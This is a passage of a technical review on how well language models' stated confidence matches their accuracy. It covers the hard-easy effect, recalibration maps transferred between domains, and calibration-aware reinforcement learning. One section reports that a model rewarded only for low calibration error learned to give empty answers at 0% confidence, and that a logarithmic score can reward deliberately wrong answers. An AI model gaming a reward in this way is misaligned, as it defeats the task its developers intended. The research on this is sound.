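If b is less than 1, confidence changes less than accuracy does. Overconfidence then shrinks as questions get easier, reaches zero at p = a / (1 − b), and turns into underconfidence beyond that point. LifeEval, the life-expectancy test, gives plausible values for a and b. The straight line through its averages for the one-year and 20-year windows has b ≈ 0.56 and a ≈ 0.29, so the error changes sign at about 66% accuracy. A model that followed this line would state 51% confidence in a subject where it is right 40% of the time, and 79% in one where it is right 90% of the time. It would look 11 points overconfident in the first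 subject and 11 points underconfident in the second, even though the same formula applies to both.

Michael and colleagues also estimated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty on LifeEval. A slope of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty, and 0 means that it adjusts fully. The slope was 1.00 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.73 for ordinary chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. The reasoning models' advantage may come partly from memory, because about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs that the model had drawn on the official US life tables, which are the answer key. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only answers without such signs.

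Some flattening is unavoidable, since a model that can't tell hard questions from easy ones does best to state its average accuracy for all of them, as in the law and chemistry example. Michael and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. This explanation fits LifeEval less well, because each question states how close the guess must be, and a guess is clearly more likely to be right to within twenty years than to within one.

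The effect also has exceptions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private four-option questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models were underconfident on these 50, where the effect predicts the most overconfidence. They mostly stated 25%, the rate for blind guessing, but were right far more often than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also cautious on these questions, yet it was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from well-known books. Its Brier score over all 200 questions was 0.367, about twice as bad as the 0.1875 expected from random guessing with a stated 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103. A model may therefore be cautious on visibly unanswerable questions and still be overconfident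 on answerable ones that it gets wrong.

### Are weaker models more overconfident?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the claim that the least competent people overrate themselves most. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, looked for it in four models, asking each model 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had the lowest accuracy (23.3%), with an average confidence of 95.7% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.726. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.122 and 75.4% accuracy.

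Several of these numbers can't be right. The HellaSwag benchmark asks for the best of four endings to a text, so blind guessing scores about 25%, but Kimi K2's recorded score is 6.6%. That points to a fault in reading or marking its answers. The reported spread of confidence is also impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence averages 86.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, so its standard deviation can be at most √(86 × 14) ≈ 34.7, but Ghosh and Panday report 41.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence averages 99.5, which limits its standard deviation to about 7, but they report 16.1.

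Even with clean data, the pattern would need no special theory, because all four models had average confidence between 86% and 99.5%, so the least accurate one was bound to have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy. This is the hard-easy effect again, with the difference in difficulty coming from the models instead of the questions. The ranking isn't consistent either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the four (80.9%) but had a worse ECE than Claude Haiku 4.5.

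Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to calibrated on ARC, a set of school science questions (92.6% right, 93.7% confident), underconfident on HellaSwag (82.9% right, 74.0% confident) and far overconfident on open trivia questions (45.9% right, 88.2% confident). All four models had their highest or second-highest expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia, the only benchmark with free-form answers, where strict marking may also have rejected some correct replies.

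### How the question about confidence is put

Twenty of the models in Cacioli's comparison were also tested on a battery of 524 questions, where they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The AUROC of these choices had no rank correlation (0.00) with the AUROC of the confidence percentages the models stated on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the battery, which made its choices useless as a signal of confidence, yet its percentages on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77. Conversely, three of Google's Gemma 3 models passed a validity check on their choices to keep or withdraw, but their percentages had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57.

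The battery and MMLU contain different questions, so this comparison can't show how much of the mismatch comes from the form of the probe. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) kept the answers fixed. It found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the identical answer presented as the user's, a difference that subject and difficulty can't explain.

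Calibration also depends on when a model is asked for its confidence, and the effect differs between models. Kale asked both before and after the model worked on the problem. On logic puzzles, asking afterwards lowered GPT-5.4's ECE from 0.48 to 0.29 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.34 to 0.47, so GPT-5.4 went from being the worse calibrated of the two to the better.

Which confidence signal works better can also depend on the model. In the tests of *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), agreement among ten sampled answers had a slightly higher AUROC than verbalized confidence for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.81 against 0.79), but a much lower one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.75 against 0.85). A team that chose sampling after testing only Gemini would be using the worse signal for Claude.

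### How much is left for the subject

Isolating the effect of subject requires two sets of questions with the same format and difficulty. SciQ and the SAT reading questions nearly meet this condition. In both, the models had to assign a probability to each of four options, and the prompts were nearly identical. Averaging Michael and colleagues' figures for the five reasoning models gives 97.5% accuracy on each set, but 91% confidence on the science questions and 84% on the reading questions. Difficulty and answer format can't explain this gap of about seven points. All 11 models were less confident about reading. The difference may come from the type of task rather than the subject, because drawing inferences from a passage is different from recalling a scientific fact.

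A second comparison changes the language of the questions but keeps the required knowledge the same. Kale translated the trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi, an Indian language with far less text online than English. ECE rose by at most about 0.05 for either model in any of the three domains. On questions written in Marathi about local news, ECE after answering was higher, at 0.29 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.19 and 0.08 on English trivia. AUROC also fell. What the models knew apparently mattered more than the language of the question. But Kale warns that the local questions differ from the translated ones in several ways, and they were probably harder, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of subject either.

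Most published contrasts between domains are less controlled than these. *BAS* (2026), which proposes scoring confidence by the decisions it supports, is typical. It reports an ECE near zero for large models on multiple-choice medical questions and severe overconfidence in harder settings, so format, subject and difficulty all change together. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for controlling for accuracy when comparing the calibration of different models, and the same precaution makes sense when comparing domains.

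On this evidence, difficulty mostly explains whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It moved the error by tens of points on the LSAT puzzles, while the best-matched pair of question sets differed by seven. Difficulty does not explain how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, since Cacioli found differences between groups that accuracy couldn't account for. Those differences are modest, however, and changing the test reversed them for GPT-5.4. For the pharmacist, how often the assistant gets contract questions wrong may be more informative than the fact that they concern law.

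### Newer models

A newer model can score better by correcting its predecessor's confident errors or by being less confident when it is wrong. Correcting old errors alone offers little protection in an unfamiliar domain where the model makes new ones. Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70%. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors, which raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77, but its average confidence was 91% on the 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 was less confident than Opus 4.1 on the errors they shared (81% versus 89%).

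*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., October 2026) reports results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, among other models. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images, all eight models tested were overconfident, and even Claude Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 points. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 87% of the text questions correctly, but no model answered more than 63.5% of the image questions correctly, so the change from text to images is again partly a change in difficulty.

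Some recent models still give very high confidence ratings. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents, with the evidence either presented cleanly or buried in other material. GPT-5.6 Sol rated nearly all its answers in the 90–100% range, averaging 98%. About 83% of those answers were right with clean evidence and 81% with buried evidence. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. Across models from six developers, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

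Breakdowns by subject are scarce for models this recent and are getting harder to produce with existing tests. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.92 for four older GPT models on 108 questions, with no steady rise from weaker to stronger models. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it can't be calculated for a model that makes no errors. The paper gives no AUROC for GPT-5.5 and calls for a harder benchmark because stronger models reach the ceiling of this one.

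The closest substitute is *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis that tests factual knowledge in six domains, including law and software engineering, and records how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. When it launched in November 2025, no model led in every domain (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. These scores reflect whether a model answers or declines, not the confidence it states. A model that attempted every question and accurately gave its guesses a 30% chance of being right would do badly on the guessing measure, although its confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

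## Whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another

If a model is predictably overconfident, a developer can correct its confidence figures without changing the model. For example, if the assistant's 95% answers about drugs are right 81% of the time, the pharmacist can read every 95% as 81%. But she based this correction only on drug questions, so she has no more reason to trust it on contracts than to trust the raw figure. Several experiments from 2026 fitted such corrections on one set of questions and tested them on another.

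### Fitting a recalibration map

The developer collects answers from the source domain, records the confidence of each and marks each right or wrong. The developer then chooses a family of functions, and a fitting procedure selects the one that scores best on the marked answers. That function is then applied, unchanged, to new confidence values.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. It turns a confidence s into log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), divides by T and converts the result back into a probability:

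corrected confidence = σ(logit(s) / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence value towards 0.5. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds of a 0.95 confidence from ln 19 ≈ 2.94 to 1.47, which lowers the confidence to σ(1.47) ≈ 0.81.

Platt scaling adds a second parameter:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. The constant b can shift all values up or down, so Platt scaling can turn 90% into 30%. Temperature scaling can't do this because it never moves a value across 50%.

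Isotonic regression sorts the answers by confidence and fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming a formula for the curve. If answers given at 80% confidence are right 70% of the time and an equal number given at 90% are right only 60% of the time, it merges the two groups and gives both 65%.

No correction method is best in every case, even within one domain. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) often got the largest improvements from isotonic regression, sometimes with only 50 marked answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) found Platt scaling the most consistent in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, where they corrected the confidence that readers perceive in phrases such as "I believe". If corrected confidence always rises with the original confidence, the answers stay in the same order, so the correction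 can improve calibration but not AUROC.

Suppose a developer fits a temperature of T = 2 in a source domain where answers given with 95% confidence are right 81% of the time, then uses the same temperature in another domain.

| Accuracy of answers given at 95% | Error of the raw 95% | Error of the corrected 81% |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (source domain) | 14 points too high | None |
| 95% | None | 14 points too low |
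| 60% | 35 points too high | 21 points too high |

The same map worsens good calibration in one target domain and partly corrects poor calibration in the other. Both results can be explained by considering a model that gives nearly every answer the same confidence c, and is right with frequency p in the source and q in the target. The map replaces c with p, so the calibration error in the target changes from |c − q| to |p − q|. If the model is overconfident in the source, the correction always helps when the target is harder than the source. When the target is easier, it helps only if q is below the midpoint between p and c, which is 88% in this example.

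### From easy problems to hard ones, and back

Ma and colleagues came close to testing the effect of difficulty alone. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and GSMHard repeats such problems with larger and less common numbers, so the subject and format stay the same. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and measured confidence as the average probability of the final answer's tokens. Llama's accuracy fell from 82% on GSM8K to 35% on GSMHard, but its average confidence fell only from about 99% to about 97%. The table shows ECE on the target dataset before and after each transfer.

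| Source → target | No correction | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K → GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard → GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSM8K → GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard → GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |

Maps fitted on the easy set always helped on the hard set, but much less than maps fitted on the hard set itself. With isotonic regression, a map fitted on the hard set cut Llama's error there to 0.064. Maps fitted on the hard set worsened calibration on the easy set in three of four cases. The midpoint rule predicts this. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, for example, is well above 67%, the midpoint between 35% and 99%. The exception was Qwen with temperature scaling, probably because Qwen's token probabilities on easy problems were so close to 1 that even a high temperature barely lowered them.

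Moving a map between models can cause much larger errors. When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen's GSM8K temperature to Llama on the same problems, ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.824. Llama is right on 82.4% of these problems, so its corrected confidence must have been close to zero. Confidence can fall below 50% because they apply the temperature to the scores of all candidate tokens, and a high value can spread the probability over the whole vocabulary. On GSMHard, Qwen's temperature lowered Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.304, but only because most of Llama's answers there are wrong. The corrected confidence must again have been near zero. A lower ECE after a transfer is therefore weak evidence that the map suits the new domain.

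### Transfers to and from obscure facts

In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one set of factual questions works on another. They used TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA (little-known people, places and works). The correction is a small neural network that converts a single raw confidence score into a probability. They fitted it separately to each of ten confidence signals from Ministral 3 8B, an open model, and averaged the results.

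| ECE by fitting set | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.271 | 0.331 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA | 0.096 | 0.133 | 0.260 |
| SciQ | 0.126 | 0.065 | 0.167 |
| PopQA | 0.206 | 0.188 | 0.138 |

All six transfers lowered the average error. The mean reduction was 0.14, compared with 0.22 for maps fitted and tested on the same set. Maps fitted on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on SciQ as SciQ's own maps, and the reverse was also true. Maps fitted on PopQA worked poorly on both, and TriviaQA's map left most of the error on PopQA uncorrected. Srey and colleagues attribute this to PopQA's rare subjects, which make it less similar to the other two sets than they are to each other.

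In their tests with few labels, eight marked SciQ answers lowered ECE on SciQ by 0.187, and 32 lowered it by 0.221. The full TriviaQA map lowered it by 0.198, about as much as 16 marked SciQ answers. The PopQA map lowered it by 0.144, less than eight marked answers did. On TriviaQA, fitting the map to only eight answers also changed how answers were ordered by confidence, and average AUROC dropped by 0.07. This can happen because the map is a neural network whose output doesn't have to rise with confidence. For the same reason, moving the map from SciQ to PopQA lowered AUROC by 0.06.

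Fedorova and colleagues ran a similar test of multicalibrated predictors on all twelve transfers among MMLU, MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and PopQA. Qwen3-8B answered 83%, 75%, 62% and 21% of the questions correctly, respectively. They used as raw confidence the probability that the model gives to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether its answer is correct.

The simplest correction was histogram binning, which replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of its bin in the source dataset. It gave a worse Brier score than raw confidence in five of the twelve directions, all of them to or from PopQA. Two of the five run from an easier dataset to the harder PopQA, where a correction should help according to the midpoint rule. But the rule assumes overconfidence, and Qwen3-8B's raw confidence was often too low. Stating 100% for every answer would have scored 0.17 on MMLU, better than the model's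 actual 0.233, so many right answers must have had low confidence. A correction fitted on MMLU raises such low values, which worsens the score on PopQA because four in five answers there are wrong.

Predictors that also use groups based on written reasoning transferred better. Another model sorted the answers into these groups by answering ten yes-or-no questions about each reasoning text, such as whether it contains an admission of guessing. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections to the reasoning groups, to topic groups, or to both. The combined version beat raw confidence in 11 of the 12 directions. The version with only reasoning groups beat the combined version in 11 of 12, and the table gives its Brier scores. The second column gives the score for always stating the target's average accuracy.

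| Tested on | Constant | Fitted on MMLU | Fitted on MMLU-Pro | Fitted on TriviaQA | Fitted on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.139 | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.240 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.186 | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| TriviaQA | 0.236 | 0.184 | 0.174 | 0.164 | 0.208 |
| PopQA | 0.166 | 0.245 | 0.203 | 0.159 | 0.125 |

Raw confidence is easy to beat when the raw scores are this poor. The constant is a stricter comparison, although it requires knowing the target's accuracy, and eight of the twelve transfers beat it. The four failures are all between PopQA and the two multiple-choice sets, which differ from PopQA in both answer format and difficulty. Predictors transferred successfully in both directions between TriviaQA and each of the other three sets. TriviaQA has short free-form answers like PopQA's and lies between the others in difficulty.

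### Recalibrating models that judge answers

The largest set of transfers comes from Afrin and Shihab's audit of language models as judges, which also found the failure of reweighting. It covers 1,176 transfers with 13 judges and eight kinds of task. In the main part, eight small judges rated answers from another small model. Afrin and Shihab fitted each map on 24 marked answers from its source and tested it on 24 answers from the target. They also fitted maps on 16 marked answers from the target.

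| Correction | Average Brier score in the target | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt, one source domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic, one source domain | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature, one source domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature, all seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature, 16 target answers | 0.243 | 9% |

Temperature scaling was the safest method to move between domains, probably because it is so limited. It can weaken extreme confidence, but it has no constant b to carry over the source domain's average accuracy, which is the part of a correction least likely to hold in another domain. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope a fell below 0.01, so the map gave nearly every answer the same confidence, close to that average.

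The gains from temperature scaling are less impressive than they look. A judge that assigned 50% confidence to every answer would have a Brier score of 0.25, slightly better than the 0.267 from a borrowed temperature. Most of the improvement may therefore come from making very overconfident judges less extreme, and it is weak evidence that the confidence patterns of the two tasks match.

Better judges gained less from corrections fitted in another domain. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299, and Platt maps from another domain made 55% of their transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the audit, these maps worsened the score from 0.232 to 0.284 on average, while maps fitted on 16 answers from the target domain improved it to 0.180 and made no transfer worse. One model can't establish a trend, but a wrong correction can do more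 harm when a judge's confidence is already good.

Afrin and Shihab also asked whether a developer could compare the judged answers' accuracy in the two domains and approve the transfer if the figures were close. The gap does carry some information, because for any map

calibration error in the target ≥ | accuracy in the target − average corrected confidence in the target |

If corrected confidence averages 75% but only 60% of the answers are right, the calibration error is at least 15 percentage points. The error can also be large when average confidence matches accuracy. For example, suppose half the answers are given 25% confidence and are right 75% of the time, while the other half are given 75% confidence and are right 25% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 50%, but the calibration error is 50 points.

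In the data, the accuracy gap correlated only weakly with the change that Platt scaling made to the Brier score (0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55). When the judges rated answers from a different model, the correlation was 0.09. Afrin and Shihab used the inequality to build a formal test, which rejects a map if the inequality implies that its error exceeds a chosen limit. With 16 marked answers, the test has to allow for a sampling error of 44 points in each accuracy figure, so it rejected none of the real maps. In simulations with 1,024 answers, it rejected 13% of the bad maps.

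In both sets of answers, though, the worse the raw confidence scored on 16 marked target answers, the worse the corrected confidence scored on the rest. A developer can use this to predict which domains will stay difficult after correction, but not whether a particular map will help there. It also requires marked answers from the target, which Afrin and Shihab found more useful for fitting a new temperature.

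### Calibrators trained on many models and tasks

A correction fitted in one domain carries over that domain's peculiarities, but a calibrator trained on many combinations of model and task might pick up patterns that recur across them. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) trained such a calibrator, CalibFormer, on three models and ten classification tasks. They tested it on four other models and eight other tasks, including medical exam questions, toxicity detection and deciding when to call a software tool.

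The method relies on prompts that contain solved examples. The model reads the examples in order and predicts each label before seeing it, so the prompt also serves as a small test with known answers. For each example, CalibFormer receives the model's two highest probabilities and three figures on how well the model did on the previous example, but never the text of the questions. CalibFormer uses this record to estimate the probability that the model's answer to the new question is right.

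"Unseen" therefore means that CalibFormer was not trained on the model or the task. It still needs marked examples from the task each time it runs. Dhar and colleagues also fitted an ordinary temperature to the same examples, so the effect of the examples can be separated from that of the training. The table gives average ECE with randomly chosen examples, using the better of their two temperature methods.

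| Model | No correction | Temperature from the prompt's examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

Training only on other models and tasks lowered the error by about 0.02 in every row, so this part of the gain is transfer. The marked examples account for the rest, which is most of the gain for three of the four models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, between five and eight examples per prompt were enough.

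CalibFormer can make confidence estimates slightly worse when they are already good. On a product-review task, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's error from 0.049 to 0.054, and from 0.043 to 0.063 when the prompt included examples similar to the question. It also works only for classification, where the possible labels are known in advance. The pharmacist could use something like it to sort contract clauses into types, if she had a few correctly sorted examples, but not to check a free-form answer about early termination.

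### Which transfers worked

The difference in accuracy between two domains matters most when a model's confidence barely varies, as Llama's did in mathematics. The correction then does little more than replace one constant with another, so whether it works in the second domain depends largely on how accurate the model is in each. When confidence varies from answer to answer, as Qwen3-8B's did, the result also depends on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level, and overall accuracy predicts it poorly.

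In the successful transfers between factual question sets, the sets were similar in both answer format and difficulty, so we can't tell which similarity mattered more. The results for GSM8K and GSMHard show that a difference in difficulty alone is enough to make a transfer fail. None of these experiments changed the subject while holding both format and difficulty fixed, which is the comparison most useful to the pharmacist.

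Corrections based on a model's behavior transferred better than those based on the subject of the questions. Fedorova and colleagues' predictors usually transferred better without topic groups. When Dhar and colleagues gave CalibFormer a numerical summary of each question's content, its average error on new tasks rose from 0.054 to 0.085, because its corrections became tied to the subjects in its training data. Signs such as an admitted guess, or a wrong prediction on the previous example, keep some of their meaning when the subject changes.

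Whether a borrowed correction helps also depends on how good the raw confidence is. Almost any moderate correction helps a model that gives 97% confidence and is right a third of the time, and most of the successes involve small models with errors of that kind. Corrections did harm mainly where raw confidence was already fairly good, as with Llama on GSM8K and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. A borrowed correction is therefore riskier for a well-calibrated assistant than for a badly overconfident one, and the pharmacist can't tell which kind hers is in contract law until someone grades some of its answers there.

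## Whether training a model to judge its own answers carries over

A developer can also train the model itself to state its confidence more accurately, instead of correcting the figures afterwards. In the earliest attempts, on models that are now long obsolete, this training carried over only in part. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. On new kinds of question, the predictions were still informative but less well calibrated. In the same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers, using its accuracy on each type of problem as the target. Its confidence stayed moderately well calibrated on types of problem left out of the training, though these were still arithmetic. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test transfer between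 more distant domains, such as mathematics and general knowledge.

### Adding calibration to the reward

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes solutions like the successful ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets a higher average reward than declining to answer, and a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model states 100% confidence or 10%.

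Damani and colleagues changed the reward in a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = a − (q − a)²

As before, a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

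The two terms might seem to conflict, because a model can avoid all squared error by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. Damani and colleagues prove that this never pays. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. The expected reward is then p², so it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if the model states 70% confidence, and 0.43 if it states 95%. An answer with a 40% chance gets at most 0.16 on average.

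When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for low squared error but not for correctness, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its calibration error and accuracy both fell to zero.

Some other scoring rules can still favor deliberately wrong answers, even with the correctness term. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, so its penalties have no upper limit. If the confidence matches the true chance p of being right, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is zero at p = 0 and then negative up to about p = 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns more than a sincere attempt with a 50% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial task in which the model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution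 over five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence, while the one trained with the squared error was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On real questions the logarithmic version did not collapse in this way, and it performed only slightly worse than RLCR.

### RLCR outside its training domain

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question comes with eight paragraphs, and answering it requires combining facts from two of them. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the answer would often be uncertain. After its answer, the model writes an analysis of what could be wrong and then a confidence. The table compares this model with the base model before training and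 with one trained on correctness alone. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Outside HotpotQA, RLCR roughly halved the base model's calibration error, while ordinary reinforcement learning increased it. But the RLCR-trained model was still off by about 21 percentage points, seven times its error on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues say calibration error is often high outside the training domain.

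The average also hides large differences between the six sets. The next table lists them by the trained model's accuracy. The last column gives the Brier score the model would get if its confidence always equaled that accuracy.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, base model | ECE, RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
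| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Calibration was best on TriviaQA, where accuracy was almost the same as on HotpotQA, and worst on CommonsenseQA and SimpleQA, where accuracy was highest and lowest. This is the hard-easy effect again. Confidence must have been mostly too low on CommonsenseQA, because a model that is right 91% of the time has little room to be overconfident, and mostly too high on SimpleQA. The trained model clearly beat a constant confidence score only on TriviaQA, although setting that constant requires knowing the model's accuracy on the dataset in advance.

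On CommonsenseQA, RLCR training turned near-perfect calibration into an error of 30 points. Damani and colleagues regard the good calibration of untreated models there as a coincidence. The model trained on correctness alone states 85% to 100% confidence whatever the question, which is close to its accuracy of about 90% on this dataset. RLCR improved AUROC from 0.62 to 0.73, so its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, though its calibration worsened.

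In the averages, too, RLCR's ability to rank answers carried over much better than its calibration. Its AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere, while its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

The researchers also ran a test that doesn't require grading the answers. If a model gives several different answers to the same question and only one can be right, its confidence in them should add up to at most 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On other datasets they were often higher, though less so than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

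The written analysis improved calibration less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model skip the analysis, its ECE outside HotpotQA rose from 0.21 to 0.26. When they added the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone, its ECE fell from 0.46 to only 0.39.

Training on mathematics gave similar results, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on five other sets. A variant that first imitated analyses written by a stronger model was better calibrated (0.18), but its accuracy on those sets was 44%, compared with 51% for plain RLCR. This variant often worked out the right answer but then gave an unrelated number as its final reply, apparently because every answer in its training had been a number. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised its accuracy to 50%.

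### Why confidence stays high on hard problems

RLCR can fail to keep a model calibrated on harder problems, even within mathematics. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the newer Qwen3-8B with RLCR and compared its results on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

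They trace this to the model's habits before training. Three open models that they sampled stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than one in twenty replies. Reinforcement learning can only reward a statement that the model actually makes, so it rarely gets the chance to encourage low confidence. In their simplified analysis, the strength with which training pushes the model towards a confidence value is

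(how often the model states it) × (its average reward − the average reward of all stated values)

Suppose a model answers 30% of a group of hard problems correctly, but states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 replies and 30% in the other. The average squared error is 0.63 for the 95% replies and 0.21 for the 30% replies, where lower is better. Because the model so rarely states 30%, training's push towards that figure is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42 ≈ 0.004. If the model stated each figure half the time, the push would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.42 ≈ 0.11, about 25 times as strong.

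Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 solutions to each training problem and assign each solution a confidence halfway between the problem's success rate and the solution's own result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, each right solution gets 0.7 and each wrong one 0.2, so the average confidence equals the success rate of 0.4. The model then learns from examples spread evenly across the whole range of confidence, but it imitates the reasoning only of right solutions. On 16 test sets, which included mathematics and general reasoning, CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods without much change in accuracy.

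### Training on agreement between answers

Steyvers and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate prepared examples, instead of reinforcement learning. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each training question ten times and counted how many replies gave the most common answer. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and used this accuracy, plus a little random noise, as the target confidence in the training examples. If answers with eight votes out of ten are right 35% of the time, the target is about 35%. After training, the model states in a single reply a confidence that would otherwise require ten samples and a map from agreement to accuracy.

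The table shows ECE for different combinations of training and test set.

| Trained on | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
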